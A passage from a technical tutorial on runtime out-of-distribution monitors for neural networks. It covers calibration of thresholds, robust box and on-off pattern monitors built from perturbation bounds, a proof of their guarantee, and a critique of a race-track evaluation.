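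Increasing the radius also has diminishing returns. Per 10,000 images, going from radius 0 to 1 removes 527 warnings on correct predictions but misses 38 errors that were previously caught, or about 14 false alarms removed per missed error. Going from 1 to 2 removes another 116 and misses another 25, which is fewer than 5 per missed error. Whether the second increase is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

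As Cheng and colleagues increased the radius to 3 on the traffic-sign network, the share of images flagged fell from 32.92% to 15.0%, 7.08% and then 4.58%, while the share of flagged images that were misclassified rose from 10.13% to 19.44%, 41.17% and then 54.54%. The share of errors caught cannot be calculated because the monitor covered only the stop sign, whereas the network's 3.27% error rate covers all 43 classes. These results, too, come from early tests of the method on small classifiers.

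A Hamming radius does not correspond to a fixed perturbation size, because the number of bits that flip depends on how many neurons are near their thresholds. On a small layer, even a small radius can also make the monitor accept every possible pattern. In the running example with average values as thresholds, the recorded patterns are 00, 01 and 10. Radius 1 adds 11, so the monitor never warns.

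### Tolerating a few neurons out of range

Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian-Based Runtime Detection of Out-of-distribution Inputs for Neural Networks*, replace the minimum and maximum with a range derived from the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each neuron, computed separately for each class:

$$[\mu_j - \kappa\sigma_j,\; \mu_j + \kappa\sigma_j].$$

They use $\kappa = 2$, which covers about 95% of the values if the distribution is Gaussian. The monitor warns when more than $m$ neurons are out of range.

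With ranges this narrow, the monitor has to tolerate some violations. If 84 independent neurons each leave their range on 4.6% of ordinary inputs, these inputs cause almost four violations each on average, and a monitor that tolerated none would warn on about 98% of them.

Hashemi and colleagues set the tolerance by picking a quantile of the votes on familiar data. To compare their monitor with the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, they adjusted the tolerance in every experiment until the two monitors had similar false-alarm rates, then compared detection. Their monitor did about as well or better on most of the datasets, and clearly better on CIFAR-10. They say both methods are still problematic for industrial use because detection is sometimes low and false-alarm rates are sometimes high.

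On MNIST, they report a detection rate of 73.5% and a false-alarm rate of 6.4% when monitoring only the last of the four layers they tried, and 80.0% and 9.8% when monitoring all four. They define the false-alarm rate as the proportion of false alarms "out of all marked inputs", but also call it the Type-1 error, which normally means the proportion of familiar inputs that trigger a warning. These two quantities can be very different when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

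They also suggest tuning the threshold on stand-ins for unfamiliar data, such as noisy or adversarial images, when no real examples are available. That is bad advice for anyone who wants the monitor to tolerate noise, because tuning this way favors thresholds that flag noisy images.

This monitor does not guarantee silence on its training inputs, and the 95% figure depends on a Gaussian shape that, in the histograms of Hashemi and colleagues, fits some neurons much better than others. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues recommends Chebyshev's inequality instead, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

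$$P(|v_j - \mu_j| \ge \kappa\sigma_j) \le \frac{1}{\kappa^2}.$$

Chebyshev's inequality allows up to 11.1% of values to fall more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.3% for a Gaussian. The difference grows when a monitor checks many neurons. Keeping the total false-alarm rate of 84 neurons below 1% limits each neuron to a rate of about 0.012%. This takes ranges of about $\pm 3.9$ standard deviations under the Gaussian assumption but $\pm 92$ under Chebyshev's inequality, and a monitor with ranges that wide would detect almost nothing.

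An ordinary box monitor can also use a tolerance without losing its guarantee for recorded inputs. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 training inputs and 84 independent neurons, about 15.5% of ordinary inputs had at least one neuron out of range, but only about 1.2% had two or more. Tolerating one violation therefore removes more than 90% of these false alarms. The benefit is smaller when neurons' values change together, because one disturbance then causes several violations.

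The drawback of counting violations is that the count doesn't reflect their size. In the running example, a monitor that tolerates one violation accepts the strange input at (0.8, 4.0), even though the second neuron is at twice its recorded maximum. It still warns on the harmless input at (1.06, 1.56), because both neurons are slightly out of range. Tolerating violations therefore works better for isolated out-of-range values caused by a limited sample than for perturbations that shift many neurons slightly.

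### Choosing the factor from held-out inputs

All these methods leave the builder with a number to choose. Conformal calibration turns a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$ into that number, with a guarantee that requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For the enlargement factor it works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ inputs from the intended operating conditions, and use them neither to train the network nor to build the boxes.
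2. Compute the score $s(x)$ for each, which is the smallest factor at which the box accepts it.
3. Sort the scores in increasing order and take the one with rank
$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$
4. Use that score as the enlargement factor, or zero if it is negative.

If the held-out inputs and the next input are exchangeable, the monitor warns on the next input with probability at most $\alpha$. As in the earlier calculation for a new maximum, the next score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. It exceeds the chosen score only if it takes one of the top $n+1-k$ ranks, which make up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of all the ranks.

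The rank must not exceed $n$, because there are only $n$ scores to choose from. This requires $n \ge 1/\alpha - 1$, which is at least 99 held-out inputs for a false-alarm rate of 1% and 999 for 0.1%. At 10 frames per second, a rate of 0.1% amounts to 36 false alarms per hour. Reducing that to one per hour means setting $\alpha = 1/36{,}000$, which requires at least 35,999 held-out inputs.

With 999 inputs and $\alpha$ = 0.1%, the rule gives the largest score. Henzinger and colleagues did the same when they chose the factor that left no false alarms. Their test set contained roughly 5,000 images of the five known digits, so the guaranteed false-alarm rate for the next such image would be about 0.02%, provided the network classifies it correctly.

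The guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets, so a particular set can give a false-alarm rate above the target. With 999 inputs, about one set in twenty gives an actual false-alarm rate above 0.3%, three times the target. With 9,999 inputs, about one set in twenty gives a rate above about 0.16%. A builder who needs to rely on one particular monitor therefore needs more held-out inputs than the minimum the theorem requires.

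If a monitor keeps one record per class, the builder can score each held-out input against the box of its predicted class, pool the scores and choose one factor for all classes. This keeps the false-alarm rate below $\alpha$ on average over the classes, but a rare class may have a much higher rate. A guarantee for each class requires as many held-out inputs in every class as the pooled guarantee requires in total. With $\alpha$ = 0.1%, the traffic-sign benchmark could barely supply that many even if the network needed none for training, because it has fewer than 1,000 training images per class.

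The same method works for other scores, such as the margin an input needs, its number of violations or its distance in bits from the nearest recorded pattern. Whole-number scores give coarser control. With the MNIST figures and a target of 1%, radius 1 flags too many images and radius 2 flags only 0.6%, so the builder must use radius 2 and accept the errors it misses.

Conformal calibration limits false alarms but not missed detections, and it widens the region as far as the held-out data require. If those data contain a few mislabelled or corrupted images, a small $\alpha$ can make the widening factor very large.

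### When operating conditions differ from the held-out data

Exchangeability is a strong condition for frames from a camera on a moving vehicle. At 10 frames per second, 999 consecutive frames cover about 100 seconds of driving in one area under similar lighting. They satisfy the formula but provide little information about driving in the evening.

One improvement is to calibrate on whole recordings. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) does this for a related threshold, on distances between learned representations. It takes one score from each recorded run, and its guarantee holds for any representation and data distribution if past and future runs are exchangeable. For a box monitor, the score of a drive would be the largest factor that any of its frames needs. The target $\alpha$ then limits the share of drives with any false alarm,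 and a target of 5% needs at least 19 calibration drives. The frames within a drive may depend on each other in any way.

*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents in predictive maintenance, met its false-alarm target on both datasets when calibrated on whole trajectories, but missed it when calibrated on single windows of data. In simulations with a 5% limit, the average false-alarm rate was between 2.1% and 3.4% as long as the machines used for calibration and those in operation came from the same source. The calibration data still have to come from the conditions in which the monitor will operate.

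New tasks break this condition. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) studies robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn images and instructions into movements. It calibrates the threshold on successful runs of known tasks and applies it to unknown tasks, acknowledging that exchangeability then holds only approximately.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the false-alarm rate can end up from its target. It tested several monitors for such robots in simulation, setting each threshold on validation data to give false alarms on 5% of successful attempts and then measuring the rate on other attempts. The monitor most similar to the ones here, a small trained network that reads the robot policy's hidden values, had a false-alarm rate of 26.5%, averaged over three random seeds. A simple monitor that warns when the arm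 stops making progress had rates of 7.25% and 7.04% with two different robot policies. One based on disagreement between sampled actions had a rate of 2.3%, below the target.

The gap between 7% and 26.5% may come partly from the test data. The hidden-value monitor was tested on tasks held out from its development, while the simpler monitors were tested on new attempts at familiar tasks. But the monitors also differ in kind, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of switching to unseen tasks. Each seed held out only three tasks, and none of these monitors is a box. The result is best read as a warning that a monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data can flag about a quarter of ordinary runs.

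Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also give a way to decide how low the rate must be. Suppose an alarm makes the robot stop and start again, which costs one reset. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, and stopping a good one wastes a reset and the work already done. If a proportion $p$ of attempts fail, the monitor pays for itself only when its false-alarm rate on successful attempts is below

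$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\text{average saving per failed attempt}}{\text{extra cost of a false alarm}}.$$

In one of the main tests, 13.7% of attempts failed. The progress monitor caught 87.9% of the failures, but it caught them late and saved only about 0.079 resets per failure. Each false alarm wasted about 1.24 resets. With 0.159 failures per success, the monitor would break even if it raised false alarms on 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.24, or about 1%, of successful attempts. Its false-alarm rate was seven times higher. Even a perfect detector that recognized every failure at once would break even at only 2.0% to 3.3%. The reset figures rest on assumptions about a simulated robot, and the losses would be very different for a car that risks a collision. Still, a builder can do this calculation from ordinary logs before choosing $\alpha$, and it may show that the usual 5% is far too high.

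### Updating the monitor in operation

If conditions change after deployment, the builder can adjust the region with data from operation. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) proposes a monitor that prompts a person for the correct label whenever it warns. For each neuron, the monitor measures how far a feature vector lies from the centre of a cluster, in units of the cluster's half-width. The largest of these values is the distance $d$, which equals $1 + s(x)$ if the centre is the midpoint of the box. Each class has a threshold $d^*$ that starts at 1, the edge of the tight box.

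If the person's label agrees with the network's prediction, the warning was wrong. The monitor does not react at once. It keeps track of its precision, the share of its warnings that were right, and adapts only when this falls below 0.9. It then moves the centres to fit the newly labelled data and raises the threshold:

$$d^* \leftarrow d^* + (d - d^*) \cdot \frac{N^*}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples of the class collected so far and $N^*$ is the number needed to learn a new class, normally 5% of the average class size. For an original class whose training data all count, $N^*/N$ is about 0.05. A false alarm at a distance of 1.3 then moves the threshold from 1 to 1.015. For a class that the network has only just learned, the ratio is near 1, and the same alarm moves the threshold almost all the way to 1.3. The monitor thus trusts its old ranges more than its new ones, which seems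 sensible.

If the label disagrees with the network's prediction, the warning was correct. Once enough examples of an unknown class accumulate, a copy of the network learns the class and the monitor gets a record for it.

Lukina and colleagues tested this on five image datasets, using networks initially trained on about half of the classes and limiting the number of questions to the person. On MNIST, the monitor's precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, was 81%, compared with 60% for a fixed box monitor and 71% for a softmax threshold. It also had the highest precision on three other datasets, but on the traffic-sign dataset it reached 67%, behind the box monitor at 70% and softmax at 75%.

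These figures depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. In the experiments, half of the stream was unfamiliar at the start. A monitor whose warnings are right 81% of the time in such a stream would be right only about 4% of the time if 1% of inputs were unfamiliar and its error rates stayed the same. Lukina and colleagues list rare novelties as a subject for future work. They also assume that a person can supply any label in real time. This is unrealistic for a moving car, though an operator could label stored warnings later.

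The update rule is biased toward fewer warnings, because the threshold only ever rises and the person sees only inputs that triggered a warning. An unfamiliar object inside the region never gets a label, so the miss is never recorded. A builder who uses this method should also have people label a random sample of accepted inputs. A smaller problem can arise when the centre is the cluster's mean. If the distribution is lopsided, a training input can lie more than one half-width from the mean, and the monitor may warn on its own training data. Using the midpoint of the box avoids this, but moving the centre during an update can bring the problem back.

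The threshold can also be adjusted automatically, without a person. A standard rule raises it by $\eta(1-\alpha)$ after each alarm and lowers it by $\eta\alpha$ after each silent step, where $\eta$ is a small step size. This keeps the long-run alarm rate near $\alpha$ however conditions change. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that the threshold also adapts to faults. If a fault permanently raises the scores by 0.3 and the step size is 0.01, the monitor gives about 0.3/0.01 = 30 extra alarms and then returns to its normal rate, with the fault still present. If the scores instead rise by 0.0001 per step, the alarm rate increases by only one percentage point. A film of dirt building up slowly on the lens could therefore block the camera's view while the alarm rate stayed close to $\alpha$.

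## Building the monitor from worst-case perturbation bounds

The methods in the last section all widen the accepted region at the monitored layer, although noise and changes in lighting occur at the input. Cheng starts from the input instead. The builder states how large an input disturbance the monitor must tolerate, computes how far such a disturbance could move each monitored neuron, and builds the record from the results. This gives a robust monitor, which provably never warns on an input within the stated distance of a recorded one.

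### Bounds for one training input

The builder picks a perturbation layer, where the disturbance enters the calculation, and a perturbation size $\Delta$, the largest change allowed in each coordinate of that layer. The perturbation layer must come before the monitored layer. Layer 0 is the input.

Let $a(x)$ be the list of $m$ values that an input $x$ produces at the perturbation layer, so that $a(x) = x$ at layer 0. Let $r$ be the rest of the network up to the monitored layer, so that the feature vector is $f(x) = r(a(x))$. The perturbation bounds of a training input $x$ are a lower value $l_j$ and an upper value $u_j$ for each monitored neuron $j$, such that

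$$l_j \le r_j(a(x) + \delta) \le u_j \quad \text{for every } \delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m) \text{ with all } |\delta_i| \le \Delta.$$

Cheng's printed definition mistakenly sets the number of components in the perturbation to the layer's index instead of the number of neurons in that layer. Under that definition, a perturbation at layer 0 would have no components. His lemma uses the right number, so the intention is clear.

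The bounds must be sound, meaning that they contain every value the neuron can reach, but they need not be as tight as possible. Cheng computed them with interval bound propagation, which carries one independent interval per neuron from layer to layer. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* that these intervals can be far too wide, even for linear activations. Loose bounds preserve the guarantee, but they enlarge the accepted region and so cause more missed detections.

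### Merging the bounds into a box

The construction loop stays the same, except that each training input now contributes its bounds instead of its feature vector. For a box monitor, the update is

$$L_j \leftarrow \min(L_j, l_j), \qquad U_j \leftarrow \max(U_j, u_j).$$

In the running example with $\Delta = 0.05$ at the input, every ReLU stays active within 0.05 of A, B or C. So $z_1 = 2x_2$ and $z_2 = 2x_1$ still hold, and each neuron's value changes by at most 0.1.

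| Point | Feature vector | Bounds for $z_1$ | Bounds for $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 2.0) | [0.7, 0.9] | [1.9, 2.1] |
| B | (1.0, 1.6) | [0.9, 1.1] | [1.5, 1.7] |
| C | (0.6, 1.8) | [0.5, 0.7] | [1.7, 1.9] |

The robust box is [0.5, 1.1] for $z_1$ and [1.5, 2.1] for $z_2$. It accepts the feature vector (1.06, 1.56), which caused the false alarm near B, and still rejects the strange input at (0.8, 4.0). The plain box triggered a warning on an average of 58% of slightly disturbed copies of the training points, while the robust box triggers none as long as the noise stays within 0.05 per coordinate.

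In this example, the robust box equals the plain box with a fixed margin of 0.1 because the network has the same slope at all three points. In a real network, sensitivity varies between inputs, so a training input whose value is well inside the plain box can set a limit of the robust box. Suppose a neuron's highest training value is 2.0, from an input with bounds [1.99, 2.01], while another input gives 1.7 with bounds [1.2, 2.2]. The robust maximum is then 2.2, from the second input. A neuron that stays off for every training input under every allowed perturbation keeps the range [0, 0], provided the bounds are tight enough to show that it stays off.

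One very sensitive training input, or one for which the bounding method gives loose bounds, can widen the box used to check every input. Logging which input sets each limit shows whether a few images cause most of the widening. If they do, the builder can record those images' plain feature vectors instead of their perturbation bounds. The monitor then loses its guarantee for perturbed copies of those images but keeps it for the rest.

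The robust box also accepts much more than the guarantee requires. The three small boxes in the table do not overlap and have a total area of 0.12, while the merged box has an area of 0.36. No allowed perturbation of a training point can produce a feature vector in the other two thirds of the merged box. More neurons make this worse. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* that a box over $d$ neurons has $2^d$ corners. For 40 neurons that is about a trillion corners, almost all with no training input nearby.

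### On-off patterns with "don't care" bits

For an on-off monitor, the bounds may show that a neuron stays on one side of its threshold $c_j$ under every allowed perturbation, or they may extend across it. Cheng's rule for each bit is:

- write 1 if $l_j > c_j$,
- write 0 if $u_j \le c_j$,
- otherwise write "–", which means "don't care".

The monitor then stores every matching pattern. For example, if a training input gives 1––0, the monitor stores 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110. Cheng extends the same rule to patterns with several bits per neuron.

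Suppose the thresholds in the running example are 0.95 for $z_1$ and 1.75 for $z_2$. The plain patterns are 01 for A, 10 for B and 01 for C, so the plain record is {01, 10}. A new input at (0.8, 0.46) differs from B by 0.04 in one coordinate. Its feature vector is (0.92, 1.6), which gives the pattern 00. This pattern is not in the record, so the plain monitor gives a false alarm.

With $\Delta = 0.05$, A still gives 01 because its bounds cross neither threshold. B gives –0 because its bounds for $z_1$ run from 0.9 to 1.1, and C gives 0– because its bounds for $z_2$ run from 1.7 to 1.9. The robust record is therefore {00, 01, 10}. It accepts the new input and still rejects the pattern 11, which the input (1.0, 0.5) produces. That input is 0.1 from the nearest training point, A, so the guarantee does not require the monitor to accept it. The robust box accepts it because the box contains the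 input's feature vector, (1.0, 2.0).

In this example, a Hamming radius of 1 would expand {01, 10} to all four patterns, so the monitor would never warn. "Don't care" bits add tolerance only for neurons whose bounds cross the threshold, and only around the training inputs where this happens.

The monitor can still stop raising alarms if $\Delta$ is too large. Once $\Delta$ exceeds 0.075, both of B's bits become "don't care", and B alone adds all four possible patterns to the record. In general, an input with $q$ "don't care" bits out of $d$ adds $2^q$ patterns, or $1/2^{d-q}$ of all possible patterns. On a layer of 40 neurons, an input with 20 such bits adds about a million patterns, roughly one in a million of the total. An input with 38 makes the monitor accept a quarter of all possible patterns. Counting the "don't care" bits for each training input would reveal this problem before deployment.

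### Storing the larger set of patterns

The extra patterns need not take up extra memory, because a binary decision diagram (BDD) skips bits that don't affect whether a pattern is in the set. But Cheng makes this point only about the patterns from one input, and it does not necessarily hold for the diagram of a whole training set.

Without "don't care" bits, $n$ patterns over $d$ neurons need at most $nd$ nodes, one per bit of each pattern, but patterns with "don't care" bits can exceed this limit. Consider 40 neurons and 20 training inputs, where the first input has a 1 at neurons 1 and 21 and "don't care" everywhere else, the next has a 1 at neurons 2 and 22, and so on. If the diagram tests the neurons in numerical order, it has to distinguish every combination of the first 20 bits, because each leaves different ways to complete a match. That takes more than a million nodes, whereas 20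 patterns without "don't care" bits would need at most 800 in any order. If the diagram instead tests neuron 21 straight after neuron 1, neuron 22 straight after neuron 2, and so on, 40 nodes are enough.

This case is extreme, but it means that a good bit order can matter even more for a robust monitor than for a plain one. Cheng and colleagues gave a practical limit of around 200 neurons for plain patterns and Hamming radii, which may not apply to robust monitors. Encoding each neuron with two bits would also halve the number of neurons that fit under any such limit.

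With a small change, the plain array that Cheng and colleagues describe in their tutorial avoids the problem. For each training input, the builder stores two bit strings, one marking the bits that matter and the other holding their values. A check compares the new pattern with each stored one only at the bits that matter. For a layer of 40 neurons, this takes 10 bytes per input, or 600 kilobytes for 60,000 images, regardless of the number of "don't care" bits. But a check may have to go through the whole list.

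A robust box doesn't have this storage problem, because it holds $2d$ numbers, the same as a plain box. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, chose boxes over more flexible geometric shapes for their own monitor partly because of this kind of efficiency. They also wanted a region that is easy to enlarge or shrink, and a box can be resized just by moving its limits.

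### The guarantee and its proof

In operation, the monitor checks each new input's feature vector against the record as before, because the bounds are used only to build the record. Cheng states the guarantee as a lemma without writing out a proof.

**Lemma.** If a robust monitor warns on an input $x'$, then no recorded training input $x$ satisfies

$$|a_i(x') - a_i(x)| \le \Delta \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, m.$$

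**Proof.** Suppose such an $x$ exists, and let $\delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Every component of $\delta$ is at most $\Delta$ in absolute value, so $\delta$ is an allowed perturbation of $x$. Since $a(x) + \delta = a(x')$, the rest of the network maps the perturbed values to $r(a(x'))$, the feature vector $v'$ of $x'$. The bounds of $x$ hold for every allowed perturbation, so $l_j \le v'_j \le u_j$ for every neuron $j$.

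For a box monitor, merging can only lower $L_j$ and raise $U_j$, so $L_j \le l_j \le v'_j \le u_j \le U_j$. Every neuron is within its range, so the monitor does not warn.

For an on-off monitor, consider what $x$ contributed for neuron $j$. If it contributed a 1, then $v'_j \ge l_j > c_j$, so the new bit is also 1. If it contributed a 0, then $v'_j \le u_j \le c_j$, so the new bit is also 0. A "don't care" matches either value. The pattern of $x'$ is therefore among those that $x$ added to the record, and the monitor does not warn. In both cases this contradicts the assumption that it did. ∎

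The proof relies only on the bounds being sound. Enlarging the accepted region preserves the lemma, just as it preserves the plain monitor's guarantee, so a builder can scale up a robust box by a factor calibrated on held-out data.

The bounds also contain the training input's own feature vector, because $\delta = 0$ is an allowed perturbation. The accepted region of a robust monitor therefore contains that of the plain monitor built from the same inputs. This means that switching to a robust monitor can remove false alarms, but the robust monitor cannot warn about any input that the plain monitor accepts.

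A more serious drawback, if the monitor is meant to catch wrong predictions, is that the lemma guarantees no alarm even when the network misclassifies the perturbed input. Small, deliberately chosen changes (adversarial perturbations) can make many networks misclassify an image. If the changed image is within $\Delta$ of a recorded one, a robust monitor with a single record for all classes will provably miss the error.

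Ordinary disturbances also cause errors, and some monitors are meant to catch them. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) tested monitors on images with added noise or changed contrast or lighting, counting only the images that the network misclassified after the change. They set the thresholds so that 10% of correctly classified familiar images triggered an alarm. On traffic signs, their monitor, which uses Gaussian ranges around clusters, caught 44% of the errors under Gaussian noise and 65% under changed lighting. On CIFAR-10, it caught 19% and 25%. A monitor built to tolerate disturbances of that strength would miss some of these errors, so $\Delta$ should stay within the range where the network is reliable.

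### Separate records for each class

If the monitor keeps one record per class, the lemma needs an extra condition. The monitor checks only the predicted class's record, so a warning implies only that no training input of that class is within $\Delta$. If a small perturbation changes the predicted class, the monitor may warn even though a training input of another class is within $\Delta$.

Suppose the network in the running example predicts class P when $z_1$ is at most 1.05 and class Q otherwise, so that A, B and C all belong to P. The input (0.78, 0.53) has $z_1 = 1.06$, so the network assigns it to Q. The monitor then compares the input's features with Q's record, which was built without B. The monitor may well warn, although the input is within 0.05 of B and P's robust box would have accepted it.

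A builder can find which training inputs are at risk by continuing the same bounds to the output layer. If the lower bound of the correct class's output exceeds every other output's upper bound, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction, and the full guarantee holds around that input. Here A and C pass the equivalent test because their upper bounds for $z_1$ are 0.9 and 0.7, but B fails because its upper bound is 1.1. Loose bounds can make an input fail this test even when no allowed perturbation would change its predicted class.

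For inputs that fail the per-class condition, the builder could add their bounds to the record of every class the perturbation might reach. This would restore the guarantee that these perturbations cause no warnings, but it is probably a bad idea. If slight noise near a training image changes the network's answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and a warning is useful. The per-class condition therefore removes part of the drawback with adversarial perturbations, although the monitor still misses the error if the wrong class's record accepts the features.

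Both per-class designs in the first section also leave out training inputs that the network misclassifies, and the lemma does not cover inputs near them.

### How many new inputs the guarantee covers

The lemma applies to a new input only if some training input is within $\Delta$ of it in every coordinate of the perturbation layer. For camera images, this condition is very hard to meet at the input layer.

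Two frames of a motionless scene with 100,000 pixels will differ if each pixel has independent Gaussian noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the difference between the frames has a standard deviation of 0.014 in any one pixel, but the largest difference over all the pixels is typically about 0.064. So $\Delta$ has to be more than six times the noise level for the perturbations allowed around the first frame to include the second. The neuron in the earlier image example has a gradient of size 0.001 for every pixel, so a worst-case perturbation with $\Delta = 0.064$ moves it by 6.4. The actual difference in noise typically moves it by about 0.0045, so the builder would have to allow for a movement some 1,400 times larger than the typical one.

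On a moving vehicle, the scene changes too. If the edge of a white lane marking shifts by one pixel, the brightness of a pixel there might change by 0.7. A $\Delta$ large enough to cover this would make the monitor useless. With a small $\Delta$, hardly any new frame from a drive will be within $\Delta$ of a training frame, so the lemma covers few of the inputs on which false alarms occur. It is more useful when recorded scenes recur almost unchanged, as with a fixed camera under steady light, or when the same stored images are compressed slightly differently.

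A builder can measure how much the guarantee covers by computing the share of held-out inputs that lie within $\Delta$ of some training input at the perturbation layer, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. If this share is close to zero, the lemma gives no useful bound on the false-alarm rate. The robust monitor may still give fewer false alarms than a plain one, but only because its region is larger.

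One reply to this objection is to measure closeness at a later layer, which Cheng's construction allows. If similar scenes produce similar values there, a new frame is much more likely to be close to a recorded one. Later layers also have fewer coordinates, which lowers the ratio of worst-case to typical movement. That ratio reached about 316 in the image example but is at most about 9 for a layer of 84 neurons.

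The drawback is that $\Delta$ no longer has a physical meaning. An engineer can measure a brightness change of 0.05 with a camera, but not a change of 0.05 in a hidden neuron. The same $\Delta$ can also cover different inputs at different layers. In the running example, $\Delta = 0.05$ at the first hidden layer happens to give the same robust box as at the input, because each monitored neuron is a sum or difference of two first-layer values. The input (0.75, 0.55) differs from B by 0.05 in both coordinates, so the guarantee at the input covers it. But at the first hidden layer, its values are (0.2, 1.3) and B's are (0.3, 1.3). The difference of 0.1 is too large for the guarantee there, although the box still accepts the input.

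When $\Delta$ is set at a later layer, the builder has to measure how far noisy or brightened images move at that layer to relate $\Delta$ to real disturbances. The lemma still holds for the hidden values, but whether it covers a given change in lighting has to be tested empirically. Late layers also discard information, so two scenes that differ in an important way may be close together there, and the monitor must then treat them alike.

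### The race-track test

Cheng tested the construction on his laboratory race track, where the monitor was supposed to detect conditions absent from the training data, including darkness, a construction site and ice on the track. Robust monitors reduced the false-alarm rate from the plain monitor's 0.62% to 0.125%, while the detection rate stayed "roughly the same". At 10 frames per second, they would still raise about 45 false alarms per hour, down from about 223.

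The robust monitor could only lose detections compared with the plain one, but the finding that detection held up is plausible. Darkness or a construction site may well move features so far outside the plain box that a moderate widening makes no difference. The test is weaker evidence about unfamiliar objects whose features fall just outside the box.

Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary, and he leaves out most of what a builder would need to repeat it. He does not give $\Delta$, the perturbation layer, the monitored layer, the type of record, the detection rates or the number of frames. The percentages would fit 5 false alarms falling to 1 in 800 frames, or 50 falling to 10 in 8,000. If the frames were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 28% to over 99% in the smaller test and from 66% to 90% in the larger one. Consecutive frames from one track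 are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

He also found that some monitors gave no false alarms but hardly ever warned about anything. He does not explain why, or say whether these were all robust monitors. Loose interval bounds are a likely cause, because they can stretch a box until almost every feature vector fits inside it, or turn most bits of a pattern into "don't care". A false-alarm rate of zero doesn't show that a monitor is useful unless its detection rate is also known.

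The most important omission is a comparison with a box enlarged without using perturbation bounds. In operation, a robust box is a plain box with a margin added on each side of each range, and any such widening gives the same number of false alarms or fewer, however the margins were chosen. The test therefore shows that a larger region helped on this track, but not that perturbation bounds are a better way to choose it. If the perturbation layer was the input, the lemma probably covered few of the test frames, and general widening would account for most of the improvement.

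A fair comparison would enlarge the plain box by a single factor until its false-alarm rate matched the robust box's, then compare detection rates on new data. A plain monitor whose record includes noisy and brightened copies of the training images would also be worth trying. Adding these copies takes little extra work and widens the ranges by roughly as much as such disturbances shift the values in practice, but it gives no guarantee.

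There seems to be no published replication of the race-track result, or any test comparing robust and plain monitors on a public benchmark. Later work that discusses these monitors includes little about building them from perturbation bounds. The tutorial Cheng co-wrote in 2023 cites his paper only for its multi-bit patterns. In their 2022 work on corners, Cheng and colleagues define the boxes with a small buffer instead of perturbation bounds. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) mentions box and pattern monitors in its review of the field, but not monitors built from perturbation bounds.

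A replication could use public images instead of a race track. *Monitizer* includes 19 published monitors, 9 datasets and 15 trained networks, and can already tune and compare monitors on several kinds of unfamiliar input. Public images would not reproduce the daily changes of light that prompted Cheng's work, but they would be enough to compare a robust box with a plain box at the same false-alarm rate.

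## Choosing the perturbation size, the layer and the bounding method

The builder of a robust monitor must first choose the perturbation size $\Delta$, the layer where the perturbation enters, and the method for computing bounds. These choices affect each other. A $\Delta$ large enough for a real camera can make a bounding method that takes little compute useless, and perturbing a later layer gives tighter bounds but changes what $\Delta$ means.

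### Measuring Δ on the sensor

A $\Delta$ copied from a robustness benchmark may not match the noise of the camera being monitored. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest between verifiers, which are programs that prove or refute statements about neural networks. Several of its image benchmarks let each pixel change by 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 of the brightness range. These sizes are conventional in research on adversarial attacks and aren't based on any particular camera. In the earlier example of a motionless scene with 100,000 pixels and a noise level of 0.01, two frames typically differed by 0.064 in at least one pixel, which is about twice 8/255.

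A builder can measure this difference by photographing a motionless scene many times, splitting the frames into separate pairs, and recording the largest pixel difference in each pair. If the pairs are exchangeable, the largest pixel difference in a new pair exceeds all of 99 recorded values with probability at most 1%. This takes 198 frames, or about 20 seconds of video at 10 frames per second. Noise usually varies with light and camera settings, so the builder should repeat the measurement in the dimmest conditions the system must handle.

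Comparing frames from one camera doesn't reveal errors that the camera makes every time. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) uses an error model from the standard ISO 5725, which splits a sensor's error into a constant calibration offset and a random error that is new in every measurement. The paper's monitor checks streams of sensor readings instead of network activations, but the split is useful here too. When one sensor measures the same quantity twice, the offset cancels and the readings differ by at most twice the largest random error. With two different sensors, the difference can be larger by up to twice the largest offset. In the paper's robot example, the acceleration sensor has a random error of up to 0.01 and an offset of up to 0.005. The appropriate $\Delta$ would be 0.02 if the robot uses the sensor that recorded the training data, and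 0.03 if it uses another sensor of the same type.

### Brightness and other one-parameter changes

A change in lighting can alter every pixel by much more than noise does, but the pixels change together. Suppose a brightness shift $b$ of at most $\beta$ affects the whole image, with independent noise of at most $\Delta$ per pixel on top:

$$x'_i = x_i + b + \delta_i, \qquad |b| \le \beta, \quad |\delta_i| \le \Delta.$$

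If $g_i$ is again the gradient of a monitored neuron with respect to pixel $i$, the neuron moves to first order by at most

$$\beta \Big| \sum_i g_i \Big| + \Delta \sum_i |g_i|.$$

In the brightness term, the absolute value is outside the sum, so positive and negative gradients cancel. A builder who ignores the perturbation's structure has to allow every pixel to change by $\beta + \Delta$ independently, which gives $(\beta + \Delta) \sum_i |g_i|$.

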